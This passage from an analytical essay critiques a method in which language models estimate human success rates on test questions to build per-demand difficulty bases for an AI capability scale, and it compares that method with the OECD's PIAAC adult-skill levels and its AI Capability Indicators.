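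Using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate, without adjustment, would have given an error of 6.8 points on ICAR, so the models removed about half of the error there. On TIMSS, the unadjusted rates were off by 12.9 points on average. Only two of the five models did better, by less than a point, and the models' estimates followed the true order of difficulty less closely than the unadjusted rates did. The TIMSS figures being compared may not cover exactly the same questions and countries, but they give no sign that the models helped.

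ICAR is also the easier case because its subgroups belong to the same mostly young, mostly American sample that the models had to predict. Generalizing from the women who took an online test to everyone who took it is a much smaller step than generalizing from those people to a 60-year-old farmer who left school at 11.

The models' estimates differed widely for the larger step. On the PISA questions, the estimates for the world's population differed from the pupils' actual results by an average of 13 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 33 for GPT-4.1. For example, if 60% of pupils solved a question and both estimates were lower by these averages, DeepSeek v3.1 would put the world's rate at 47% and GPT-4.1 would put it at 27%.

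The errors also followed a geographical pattern. Romero and colleagues grouped the TIMSS countries, and in the group containing the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the estimates correlated moderately with the true results, at about 0.59. In the other group, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates were no guide to which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance and argue that a predictable weakness is better than a random one. However, the second group includes Finland as well as Singapore, Korea, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, so differences between school curricula may be a better explanation. Either way, this is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the world, because most people don't live in countries like those in the first group.

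### What the estimated bases imply

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to calculate a separate base for each kind of demand. For each one, they took the questions in which that demand was the highest, averaged the estimated difficulty at each rubric level and fitted a line through the averages. The base is B = 10^m, where m is the line's slope.

The bases range from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning and 1.6 for comprehension to 32 for volume, the time a task takes. One more level of volume therefore divides the number of people who succeed by 32, while one more level of comprehension reduces it by less than half. If this is right, a system that scores level 4 on everything would still compare very unevenly with people across the scales.

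But the slope is only part of the line, and the starting height matters too. The table shows how many people could answer a level 4 question if a scorer uses the base alone, in L = −log_B(p), and if the scorer uses the whole fitted line with the added constant:

| Demand | Base | From the base alone | From the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 89,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,400 |
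| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 71 |

For spatial reasoning, the two readings differ by a factor of nearly thirty. Taken literally, the fitted line also implies that only one person in 35 can answer a level 1 spatial question, which the rubric rates as a very low demand. A base near 1 causes the opposite problem. With the comprehension base, a question that 5% of people can answer would be at level 6.4, beyond the end of a rubric that stops at "5 and above".

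Part of the problem is that school tests contain few questions that only one person in 1,000 could solve, and each line is fitted to at most five averages. On the scale for understanding other minds, the slope was negative, which would mean that more people succeed as the demand rises. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions at levels 3 and 4, and they leave that scale out of their table of bases.

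They also mix up people and machines when they explain the bases. They write that volume has a high base because longer inputs are a steep barrier for a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. But the base is supposed to describe how many people succeed. It comes from language models' guesses about people, and those guesses may partly reflect what is difficult for models.

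Romero and colleagues expect the objection that this is circular, and they answer it with an analogy. People could adopt the average human foot as a unit of length and still use it to measure feet correctly. They are right about the unit. A slightly wrong average would still give a good ruler, and a system's progress on it from year to year would be real. But the claim that a foot is longer than 90% of feet depends on knowing the distribution, and here AI models estimated the distribution against which other AI models would be judged.

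Testing people at the lower levels would be feasible. In a sample of 2,000 adults, the size test publishers already use, about 20 people would correctly answer a question that one person in 100 can answer, which is enough to show whether the estimate is roughly right. Estimates for the upper levels would still rely on extrapolation.

### Levels with a known share of adults

The OECD has already measured adults against defined levels of reading and mathematics. Its Survey of Adult Skills, usually known as PIAAC, tests representative samples of people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and other skills. It places questions and adults on the same scale, using a model from the same family as Rasch's. The OECD divides the scale into levels and describes what people at each can typically do. In literacy, the lowest levels involve finding a single fact in a short text, and the highest involve weighing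 evidence across long or conflicting texts.

Because the samples represent whole populations, the OECD can also estimate the share of adults at each level. In the 2023 survey, on average across the participating OECD countries, about 26% of adults were at Level 1 or below in literacy and about 12% were at Level 4 or 5. A system at the lower edge of Level 4 would therefore be at about the 88th percentile of adults in those countries, and the description of Level 4 would show what kind of reading that involves.

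The OECD has used expert judgment to compare AI with these levels. For *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), it asked a panel of computer scientists which PIAAC questions AI could answer. They thought that the technology of 2021 could answer about 80% of the literacy questions and about two thirds of the numeracy questions, though they disagreed more about numeracy. No system took the test for that study, and AI has changed enormously since 2021. The method would be much stronger if researchers tested current models on the actual questions, kept the questions private, and placed each model on the scale based on its answers.

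In 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which have nine scales, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth represents full human equivalence. The OECD's experts put the leading systems of late 2024 at Level 2 or 3 on every scale. The levels are described but not tied to measured shares of adults, so Level 3 for creativity can't be converted to a percentile the way Level 3 for literacy can.

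Someone could define a well-educated adult's reading ability as Level 4 of PIAAC. Anyone who disagreed would know what that level requires and that roughly one adult in eight in OECD countries reaches it. PIAAC has no such levels for long-term memory or hearing, which together make up 30% of the AGI Score.
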